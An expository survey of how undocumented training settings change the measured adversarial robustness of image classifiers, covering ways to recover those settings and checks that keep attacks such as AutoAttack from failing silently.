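Most work on settings in adversarial training dates from 2019 and 2020. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. A ranking of the methods based on their released checkpoints would also reflect these differences in settings.

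They then trained their own models at a budget of 8/255 to see how much the choices matter. The results for weight decay on WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, were:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

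The abstract of "Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" reports that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. That holds for the 10-step attack, where the difference is 7.2 points, but under the stronger AutoAttack it is 5.8 points. Clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points, so an evaluator could not tell from it that the training settings differed.

If ImageNet models respond as these did, an effect of 5.8 points could produce the whole five-point gap between the hypothetical classifiers P and Q. Pang and colleagues retrained models with TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked version. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added two to four points under AutoAttack, and the retrained models overtook newer methods that did not use extra data.

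In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found almost no effect from the same change. Their WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network, reached 50.72% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 50.80% with 0.0005. They trained for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate halfway through, whereas Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and lowered it at epoch 100.

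The learning-rate schedule might explain the disagreement, because Pang and colleagues saw robust accuracy start to fall earlier in training when weight decay was low. But when they lowered the learning rate before that point, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best result. Neither paper shows which difference was responsible. In practice, the effect of one unknown setting can depend on others that are also unknown.

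Gowal and colleagues tested many other changes to the same network, with a combination of strong attacks close to AutoAttack. Ten runs of their default recipe varied by about 0.23 points around the average, which gives a rough scale for judging the rest:

| Change to the default recipe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.80% |
| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | 51.68% |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 52.31% |
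| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | 51.31% |
| 2 attack steps in training | 47.75% |
| 1 attack step in training | 33.48% |
| RandAugment, a stronger image augmentation | 47.37% |
| No weight decay | 45.74% |
| 500,000 additional unlabelled images | 56.71% |

Apart from the extra data and the one-step attack, most of these effects are a few points or less, but they can add up. On the larger WRN-34-20, Gowal and colleagues raised measured robustness from 52.91% to 56.82% without extra data by combining the TRADES loss, weight averaging, a different activation function and a larger batch. Two model files with the same number of layers and the same training images could easily differ by four points because of such settings.

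The gain of 0.9 points from a larger batch depends on the learning rate, which Gowal and colleagues raised along with the batch size. Pang and colleagues tested batch sizes with and without scaling the learning rate on WRN-34-10, using the 10-step attack. When they scaled it, all batch sizes from 64 to 512 gave between 54.9% and 56.6% robust accuracy. When they left it at 0.1, a batch of 512 gave only 50.2%, a loss of more than six points. If a model page lists the batch size but not the learning rate, most of the uncertainty about the batch size's effect on robustness therefore remains.

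The strength of the training attack can matter more than any other training setting covered here. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) retrained an ImageNet model using adversarial logit pairing, which trains on clean and attacked versions of each image and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the two. Their model did much better than the original, so they changed the settings one at a time to find out why. Changing the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule made little difference under a 2,000-step attack, but increasing the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised robust accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%.

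The same two models scored 47.3% and 48.8% under a 10-step attack, so a weak test would have missed this effect. The effect also depended on the training method. For a network trained only on attacked images, reducing the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered the score by only 3.3 points. Both results used a budget of 16/255 and an attack that had to produce a particular wrong class, so the scores are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

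The choice of initial weights, which few people record, may also affect robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of up to 50% between ways of choosing them, mainly in graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network of connected items. The paper also derives an upper limit on the damage an attack can do, which grows with the size of the initial weights and the number of epochs. In its basic form, the limit contains a factor of 2 to the power of the number of epochs for every layer. That is about 10³⁰ per layer after 100 epochs, so the limit is far too loose to predict a real model's robustness. The experiments are a reason to ask how a model was initialized, but the effect would have to be measured separately on image classifiers.

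### Whether optimizer, schedule and architecture matter

Zimmer and Karame left these three choices out of their main experiment because earlier research had found that they have "only minimal impact on robustness". The original result is narrower than that phrase suggests, so it may not justify ignoring these choices in an evaluation.

It comes from Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, who built ensembles of three, five or seven classifiers. Each member trained on its own part of CIFAR-10 and tuned its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay. In some ensembles all the members shared an architecture, optimizer and schedule. In others, each member drew one or more of these at random. The researchers attacked the ensembles by transfer and used a regression to estimate what each kind of variety contributed:

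| Feature of the ensemble | Change in robust accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Members differ in optimizer | −0.1 | −1.3 to 1.0 |
| Members differ in architecture | +0.8 | −0.4 to 1.9 |
| Members differ in schedule | −0.9 | −2.0 to 0.3 |
| One more member | +2.9 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Members tune their settings separately | +34.5 | 32.6 to 36.4 |

The first three intervals include zero, so mixing optimizers, architectures or schedules within an ensemble made no clear difference. The regression does not estimate the effect of changing a single model's optimizer, but Pang and colleagues tested this. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 48.5% under AutoAttack when the training optimizer was stochastic gradient descent and 42.4% when it was AdamW.

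Tuning may account for some of the contrast. Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for AdamW, whereas Andreina and colleagues searched for settings that suited each member's optimizer. The choice of optimizer may matter a good deal only when the other settings haven't been tuned to it, and the model file does not show whether they were.

The 34.5 points for separate tuning are also hard to interpret, because the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of splitting the data. The ensembles without separate tuning came from public training code, and each of their members was trained on the full dataset.

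Later results from Zimmer and Karame suggest that splitting the training data could account for much of the effect. At the default settings, their ensemble of seven models trained on the full dataset scored 0% under transfer. An ensemble of seven models with the same settings, each trained on a seventh of the data, scored 63%. With three models, the difference was only seven points. Training set size is therefore another relevant unknown, even when the evaluator knows which dataset the images came from.

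### When every model scores close to zero

A training setting can add little to a robustness score that is already near 100%. Andreina and colleagues repeated their experiment on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, where the ensembles without separate tuning already had a robust accuracy of about 95%. The change that had added 34.5 points on CIFAR-10 added 0.3 points on FashionMNIST.

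White-box attacks can reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained models to zero. The conventional CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0%. Xie and Yuille tried to make an ordinary ImageNet network robust by readjusting its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, on attacked images. They left the filters learned from clean images unchanged, and the network still scored 0% under their 2,000-step attack.

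The models trained at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001 differ by 48 points under transfer attacks, but both would probably score near zero under a strong white-box attack at 8/255. This is a prediction, because Zimmer and Karame tested only attacks that do not use the target's weights. Two scores near zero would not show that the learning rate has no effect on robustness, because the attack would be too strong at that budget to reveal one. The same thing happens in their transfer results, where all six learning rates from 0.02 to 0.4 give 0%.

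Two models that both score 0% at 8/255 might score 40% and 20% at 1/255, so an evaluator who needs to separate them can repeat the attack at smaller budgets. The evaluator can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction and compare those sizes between the models. Either method can reveal a difference in resistance to very small changes, even though neither model is robust at 8/255.

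Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models rarely have this problem at the standard budget. The ten such models from RobustBench that *Auto-ART* examined score between 43% and 71%, far from both limits, so a difference of several points caused by weight decay or training data can show up in full.

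## Recovering the missing settings, and whether they are enough

An evaluator can often find part of a downloaded model's training recipe in public documents, and can sometimes infer a little more from the model itself. But a document may describe a different training run from the one that produced the weights. Even a recipe that looks complete may not be enough to reproduce the published results. One team followed a published recipe closely, and their model's robust accuracy was almost four points lower than the published figure.

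### Where to look

The paper and its appendix usually give the architecture, dataset, optimizer, main hyperparameters and training attack. They describe the planned experiment, and page limits push some details into the code. Other steps are hard to find in either place. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, points out that authors sometimes raise a benchmark score by averaging predictions over several models or several altered copies of each input, then barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the released code. A robust accuracy measured that way would not be the accuracy of the single network in the released file.

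The next place to look is the code repository, whose configuration files give exact values. The default configuration may not be the one used to train the model, since many training programs let the user override any setting at launch. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 confirmed mismatches between papers and code, mostly in AI research. It excludes default hyperparameters that differ from the paper if the user can set the paper's values through a configuration file or a command. That makes sense for judging whether code implements a method, but it leaves out the mismatch most likely to mislead someone looking up a learning rate. About a quarter of the 92 concern the loss function, so an evaluator should check that the formulas in the paper and code match, as well as the numbers. The collection cannot be used to estimate how common mismatches are, because it started from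 complaints in code repositories and reports of reproduction attempts.

Some mismatches between a paper and its code are large enough to matter for robustness. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while its released code uses 0.001. In Zimmer and Karame's CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy under transfer attacks differed by 17 points between those two learning rates. An automated check of 36 papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, flagged 238 contradictions between paper and code, though nobody has confirmed them by hand.

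The repository may also contain the wrong version of the code. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, a 2026 study of bioinformatics software, found that one project's authors had mistakenly uploaded an earlier version, which lacked a loss term described in their paper. Other projects in the study released trained models and processed data but no training code. The repository's history can help, because the last version before the weights appeared is a better guide to the training run than the current one.

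The third place to look is the model card, the description page that accompanies a shared model. On Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, training software can write the card automatically from the settings it used. Those values are fairly trustworthy for that run. A hand-written card is less reliable, because its author may have copied text from a related model's card or updated the weights without updating the card.

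Library metadata consists of short machine-readable fields, such as a model's architecture, its dataset and the parent model it was fine-tuned from. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, gathered 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face and found that the parent field was mostly empty. They instead used ChatGPT to extract the parent's name from the model card, and it was right for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. That figure measures how accurately ChatGPT read the cards, some of which may be wrong. An evaluator who finds a parent then has to look for the parent's training settings as well.

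Training logs are the best evidence when they exist, because they record what happened during a run, including the epoch at which it stopped. The evaluator still has to confirm that the log belongs to the released weights, for example by checking that the final clean accuracy matches. Developers sometimes also upload a file saved for resuming training, which usually contains the optimizer's state, including its momentum, weight decay and current learning rate. That learning rate can be far below the initial one, since a cosine schedule brings it close to zero by the end of training. Hugging Face's training software saves all its settings in training_args.bin, which many people leave in the repository. Opening such a file can run hidden code, so the evaluator should do it on an isolated machine.

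The last resort is to ask the authors. They can correct the record, as the bioinformatics case shows, but they may misremember a run from years ago, so asking for the released model's configuration file and log is safer than asking for the learning rate. The request should also include how many runs they discarded. The table of checkpoints recommended earlier should list the source of each value, because "0.1 (repository default)" is weaker evidence than "0.1 (training log)".

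### How often developers give the details

Most of the figures on documentation come from Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of 74,970 had a model card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often, in 74.3% of cards, but only 39.5% of those sections mentioned hyperparameters. Hyperparameters were therefore mentioned in the training sections of about 29% of cards, or for roughly one in eight of all models.

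In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people read the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. About 59% of the cards gave no hyperparameters, 68% gave no information on the training data and 85% left out the training procedure. In the most recent survey, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) took the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026 and compared the top 100 with a random 200 from the rest.

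| Study | Cards examined | Cards that give hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 of all kinds, 2022 | about 29% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 popular sentiment models, 2024 | about 41%, at least in part |
| Choi and colleagues, random sample | 198 fine-tuned language models, 2026 | 65% |
| Choi and colleagues, top 100 | 98 fine-tuned language models, 2026 | 34% |

These figures do not establish a trend, because the studies sampled different kinds of model and counted differently. The comparison between the two groups in the last survey is more informative. Half of the random sample used the automatically written card, which includes hyperparameters, but only 16% of the top group did. Developers of popular models more often write their own cards and leave the settings out. Kadasi and colleagues found that popular models had more complete cards overall, so even a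 long, polished card may omit the learning rate.

Automatic cards also have a weakness. In the random sample, 56% of cards list a seed, and 84% of those list 42, the software's default. Only three of the 198 cards report results from more than one training run. Two cards across both groups state that the released model was the best of several seeds, but they give only that model's score.

Training data is harder to trace than hyperparameters. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets. Surveys with broader categories can report higher disclosure rates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of 100 cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements, but a card can cover all three without giving the weight decay or the augmentation.

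For the largest developers, the main source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and found an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the indicators are new and several others are stricter.

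The scores for training are lower still. On average, companies met 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, and eight of the 13 met none. About half disclosed the stages of training and the goal of each. Only IBM released code that lets others train its model. No indicator specifically covers the learning rate, the batch size or the number of discarded runs, so even a perfect score would leave gaps for a robustness study.

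According to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that release their weights did better than the rest in every part of the Index. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential of these companies, disclosed only one of the five properties of their training data, its size. An evaluator who downloads one of their models can examine every weight but can't check whether the test questions were in the training data.

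### What the model itself reveals

If the documents don't give the training settings, the model's behaviour may offer clues to them. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2018) trained thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits with known settings, then trained a second model to predict those settings from a classifier's answers. With 100 queries, the best method identified twelve attributes with an average accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 35% for guessing. It did well on some aspects of the architecture and identified the optimizer nearly 80% of the time, but it identified the batch size, which had three options, only a little more than half the time.

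Those results hold for targets that resemble the training examples, which are small networks for the same task with settings from the same short lists. Extending the method to robust image classifiers could take 200,000 GPU hours for 5,000 examples, at up to 40 GPU hours for each adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The predictor would still be unreliable for a model with a setting outside the lists.

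Someone who has the weights can try a calculation instead. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, start from the fact that training aims for a point where the slope of the objective is zero. With average training loss L, weights θ and weight decay λ, that means

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\theta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{\lambda} = -\frac{\theta^{\top}\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

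The second expression is the value of λ that comes closest to satisfying the first for all the weights at once. Suppose a model has only one weight, equal to 4, and the loss has a slope of −0.002 there. The weight decay term, λ times the weight, must cancel that slope, so λ is 0.002/4, or 0.0005.

Wang and Gong recovered the setting accurately for models such as linear and logistic regression, whose training reaches a minimum. Downloaded image classifiers rarely meet the conditions for this method. The calculation requires the training data and the exact loss, which for an adversarially trained network includes the training attack. It also requires training to have run to completion, but many robust models are trained with early stopping.

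Normalization layers cause a further problem. In many image networks, one follows each convolution and cancels any change in the overall scale of that convolution's weights. Doubling the weights then leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope of the loss in the direction of θ is zero. The formula therefore returns a weight decay of zero for those convolutions, whatever value the developers used.

Tracing a model's parent from its weights works better. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, while networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this difference into a statistical test and applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. The test correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. That version of the test makes assumptions about the architecture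 and training, and it does not cover cases where a developer rearranges the weights to hide their origin.

Knowing a model's parent narrows the search considerably, because the parent determines the starting weights and much of the data. An attacker can also exploit this knowledge. However, it does not reveal the fine-tuning settings. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes predicting missing catalogue fields from models' configuration files. These predictions rely on what similar models have in common, so they are most likely to fail for a model trained in an unusual way, which is when an evaluator most needs the information.

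### A recipe that did not reproduce its result

An evaluator who recovers the full training recipe may still not obtain the same robustness. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reported a robust accuracy of 63.58% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reported 59.92% using what it describes as the same setup.

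The setup was detailed, specifying a wide residual network with 70 layers (WRN-70-16), one million synthetic images, the TRADES loss with ten attack steps, 400 epochs, and weight averaging during training. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own training program from the papers' descriptions and consulted the code released with them. They also followed advice from an independent reimplementation, such as not updating the normalization layers' statistics while computing the attack. When the result fell short, they rechecked the code, architecture and hyperparameters but found nothing that explained the shortfall.

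Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.66 points. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments, ten runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. If the larger network varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and the gap is 11 times that. Publishing the best of many runs would not explain it either, since the best of 100 would typically be only 0.6 points above the average. However, the ten runs used a smaller network and no synthetic images, and Debenedetti and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat their own runs. They estimate that a single run of this kind takes more than 16 days on four GPUs.

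A difference in testing does not look like the cause. Both teams used AutoAttack, and although Debenedetti and colleagues decided when to stop training by attacking part of the test set, that would tend to raise their final score slightly, not lower it.

An unnoticed difference in training seems more likely. The activation function may have differed, since Debenedetti and colleagues list GELU, whereas the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues recommends Swish, a similar smooth function. If the 2021 model also used Swish, the two setups differed, but such a small change would probably not account for the 3.66 points on its own. A learning rate that did not suit the batch size could have a larger effect, since Pang and colleagues lost over six points that way under a weaker attack.

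Other results from the same experiments also suggest that something outside the listed settings mattered. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models, and the best reached 60.14%. They also built a regression that predicts robust accuracy from six features of a recipe: the number of parameters, synthetic data, activation function, loss, attack steps and weight averaging. It worked well on configurations not used to fit it. But by their description, the 2021 model and their rerun have the same six features, so the regression would predict the same score for both. It works within one team's training program but would miss differences between programs that those features don't capture.

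Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the original technique may be brittle, meaning that small changes in the training setup can undo its gains. Their result fits that explanation, but a large unnoticed difference in the setup would explain it equally well. To show that a technique is brittle, someone would have to find a small change that causes a large loss. The most direct way is to run the original program several times, then replace its parts one by one with those of the new program until the score drops. Each run takes 1,500 GPU hours, so few groups have enough compute to do this.

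Later work has raised scores but has not settled whether the 2021 recipe produces the disputed figure. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), from another team, came close to that figure, reaching about 63% with a smaller network and one million synthetic images, but its images came from a newer generator. Testing the WRN-70-16 that RobustBench offers from the 2021 paper would not settle the question either, because that model was trained with 100 million synthetic images, not one million.

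Failures like this also occur outside adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues had five people independently try to reproduce each of 1,463 measurements published in the 36 ICML papers, using the papers' own code. The published score was compatible with their results for 70.3% of the measurements. Another 12.7% could not be run because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. The remaining 12.5% ran but gave a different number, which is about 15% of the measurements that ran.

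The true rate for retraining is probably worse. Wang and colleagues had dropped papers that lacked usable code or needed too much compute, and 398 of the 1,029 successes involved only evaluation. Their test was also lenient for unstable methods, because it accepted a published score within about three standard deviations of the five new results.

They then gave the 1,029 reproducible measurements to four AI models working as coding agents. With the paper and the original code, the agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. With repaired code, instructions for installing the right software, scripts for launching each experiment and a written guide, they succeeded 92.6% of the time. Removing the repaired code or the software instructions lowered the success rate most. Even a complete list of hyperparameters leaves out much of what the agents needed.

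### Using a documented model instead

If the missing settings matter and the search fails, researchers can switch to a model whose developers published the data, code and logs. Anyone can then look up the settings and check whether a test image or prompt was in the training data. DataDecide, a collection of language models trained on different data recipes under matched conditions, also lets researchers compare the recipes directly.

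Such releases are uncommon among well-known language models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Exceptions include a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code, and IBM, which met every indicator on training in the 2025 Transparency Index.

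A model can be expensive to retrain even when its training settings are fully documented. IBM told the Index that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and another $2 million for the search for good hyperparameters. Researchers who have the published settings can skip the search but must still pay for the run, so most groups will still study the one released checkpoint.

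The larger drawback of substituting a documented model is that it may not be one anyone uses. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 60% of harmful requests to a documented model and on 20% of the same requests to a popular undocumented one. Researchers can look for the causes of the 60% rate in the documented model's training data. They cannot explain why the popular model is harder to break, because its training details are not public. But a hospital that runs the popular model needs to know the 20% rate, and testing only the documented model would not measure it.

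Whether to use a documented model or a widely used one therefore depends on the claim. Researchers can use a documented model to study how training data affects robustness, since that question does not require a particular model. To study the risk from a widely used model, they have to attack that model. If the budget allows, they can develop an explanation on the documented model, use it to predict how the widely used model will respond to a new attack, and then run the attack. A wrong prediction would show that the explanation does not carry over. A correct one would support it, though an unknown difference in training could still have produced the same result.

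## Attacking a model whose training is unknown

An evaluator can measure a checkpoint's robustness without training records, but unknown training choices can make an attack fail, which makes a vulnerable model look robust. Anyone with the checkpoint can check for signs of most of these failures. Transfer attacks are harder to interpret because their results depend on how both the surrogate and the target model were trained.

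### Checking the input pipeline

The first step is to reproduce the published clean accuracy, which depends on how the images are preprocessed. For a typical ResNet-50, the code resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*). Most pipelines then normalise the colour channels. Other checkpoints expect a different resolution, crop or pixel range.

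The measured accuracy should match the published figure almost exactly on the same images the developers used, but it can differ by chance on a different sample. If the published figure is 78.6%, the standard error on 5,000 new images is about 0.6 points. A result of 74% would therefore almost certainly mean the pipeline or the file is wrong.

A pipeline error can raise or lower the robustness score. The wrong crop or normalisation usually lowers both clean and robust accuracy, so the model looks weaker than it is. An error in the units of the perturbation budget can make the model look stronger. Suppose the evaluator wants a budget of 4/255 but applies it after the code has divided each channel by a standard deviation of 0.225, a typical value for ImageNet. The attack can then change each value by only 0.9/255 on the original pixel scale.

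The same attack budget can allow different changes to an image, depending on where a model's pixels are rescaled. Some TensorFlow models rescale pixels from a 0 to 255 scale to a −1 to 1 scale inside the network, while others leave this to separate code (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025, *Defense That Attacks*). A change of 1 on the second scale equals a change of about 128 on the first. Awad et al. added a preprocessing layer to every model that lacked one, so that the budget allowed the same change to the image in all of them.

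The clean test cannot detect a units error, because it involves no perturbation. The evaluator should also save some attacked images and measure the largest change to any value on the original 0–255 scale. At a budget of 4/255, this change should never exceed 4.

An attacker who doesn't use the target's weights may not know its preprocessing either. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other models, using images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The models' average accuracy on the perturbed images was 86.16% without each model's own resizing and cropping and 87.79% with them, so skipping these steps made the models look slightly more vulnerable than they would be in use.

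The effect on query attacks can be much larger. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied attacks that use only the model's top label. A single preprocessor in front of the classifier made the best of these attacks up to seven times less effective. According to *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), attacks designed with the preprocessor in mind easily overcome this protection. An evaluator who has both the checkpoint and its input code should therefore attack them together as one model.

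### How training choices can make an attack fail

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. Let z_i be the network's raw output for class i, known as a logit, and p_i the probability computed from the logits. For an image x with correct label y, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

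The sum runs over the wrong classes, so if the model is almost certain of the correct class, all their probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. If a two-class model has logits of 5 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, which still leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single precision rounds to zero. The usual ℓ∞ attack needs only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can use very small gradients, but a gradient of exactly zero gives it no direction.

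Weight decay, the length of training and any scaling factor in the loss can all affect the size of the logits, and an evaluator may know none of them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows on a published CIFAR-10 defence that large logits can make an attack fail. Nearly all the entries of the defence's gradients were zero, so the standard attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant does not change any prediction, but it restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy. An evaluator can repeat this test on any checkpoint with divisors of 10, 100 and 1,000, and any change in the measured robustness is caused by the attack.

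Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class, can cause a different problem. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class, and the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the rest by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. A network may learn to keep that gap nearly constant around each training image. The logits then hardly respond to small changes in the pixels, and the gradient may not lead an attack to a successful perturbation even if one exists nearby.

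Label smoothing is a reason to try more than one loss, but it is not by itself a sign of false robustness. Djilani and colleagues list it among the techniques used to train the ImageNet classifier Swin-L, which still has a robust accuracy of 59.56% under AutoAttack.

### Signs of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the common failures into automatic checks. They had good reason to, since researchers had found 13 defences with overestimated robustness that were published after Carlini and colleagues' guidelines. Each check needs only the model and a record of the attack:

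| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Treat that part as if it passed its input through unchanged when computing the gradient |
| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| The software returns the last image it tried, not the best | An earlier image fooled the model but the final one does not | Keep the best image |
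| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack works on a simplified copy of the model | The result fools the copy but not the real model | Include every component in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck where the loss is flat | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Use a different loss |

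The last check works because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the image with a picture of something else. If the attack fails even without that limit, it is not searching properly.

Pintor and colleagues recommend running the first two checks on a small random sample before the main attack, since either of the faults they detect would waste the whole run. The next three checks come after the attack, and the unlimited-budget test comes last, if the attack still fails for no known reason. A stronger attack may still succeed against a model that passes all six.

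The third failure is a software bug unrelated to the target model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the standard gradient attack of each of the four most widely used attack libraries at the time.

Random restarts and additional losses help because attacks often fail on different images, so an image should count as robust only if it survives every attempt. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack using cross-entropy leaves 500 of them correct. A second attack with another loss is weaker overall, leaving 520 correct, but it breaks 40 of the 500 that survived the first attack. Only 460 images survive both, so the robust accuracy is 46%, rather than the 50% measured with the first attack alone.

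### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, applies this principle with four attacks. Croce and Hein chose them to fail in different ways and to need no adjustment for each model:

- a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size
- the same method with a second loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also aimed at nine wrong classes
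- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses up to 5,000 queries but no gradients

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. In the first two, the step size starts at twice the budget. At set points, if fewer than 75% of recent steps have increased the loss or the best result has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. Adjusting the step size this way avoids the need for one fixed value that suits every model, including those with unusual training.

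The second loss removes the dependence on the size of the logits. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both halves of the fraction by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes, and the version in AutoAttack needs four, so an evaluator with a two-class model has to use another loss.

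The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. For a given loss, switching to the adaptive rule from the fixed step size that most often worked best lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

They also ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

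### Tuning the attack to the model

Later research tried to improve attacks by adapting them to each checkpoint. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated 12 robust models from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. It used a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model instead of working within a fixed budget. The attack tightens its limit on perturbation size when the current image fools the model and loosens it otherwise.

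One run of an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the model misclassifies one of five images without any attack, and the smallest successful perturbations for the others are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. The model's robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255.

For each model, Mura and colleagues tried 12 combinations of loss, optimizer and step-size schedule. They ran 32 trials of each combination, using earlier results to choose the next settings, and then tested the best combinations on 1,000 separate images. The table gives robust accuracies for four of the models, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. APGD is the adaptive gradient attack from AutoAttack, and the table shows the lower of its scores with the two losses:

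| Model | Untuned minimum-norm attack | APGD | Tuned minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2023), CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

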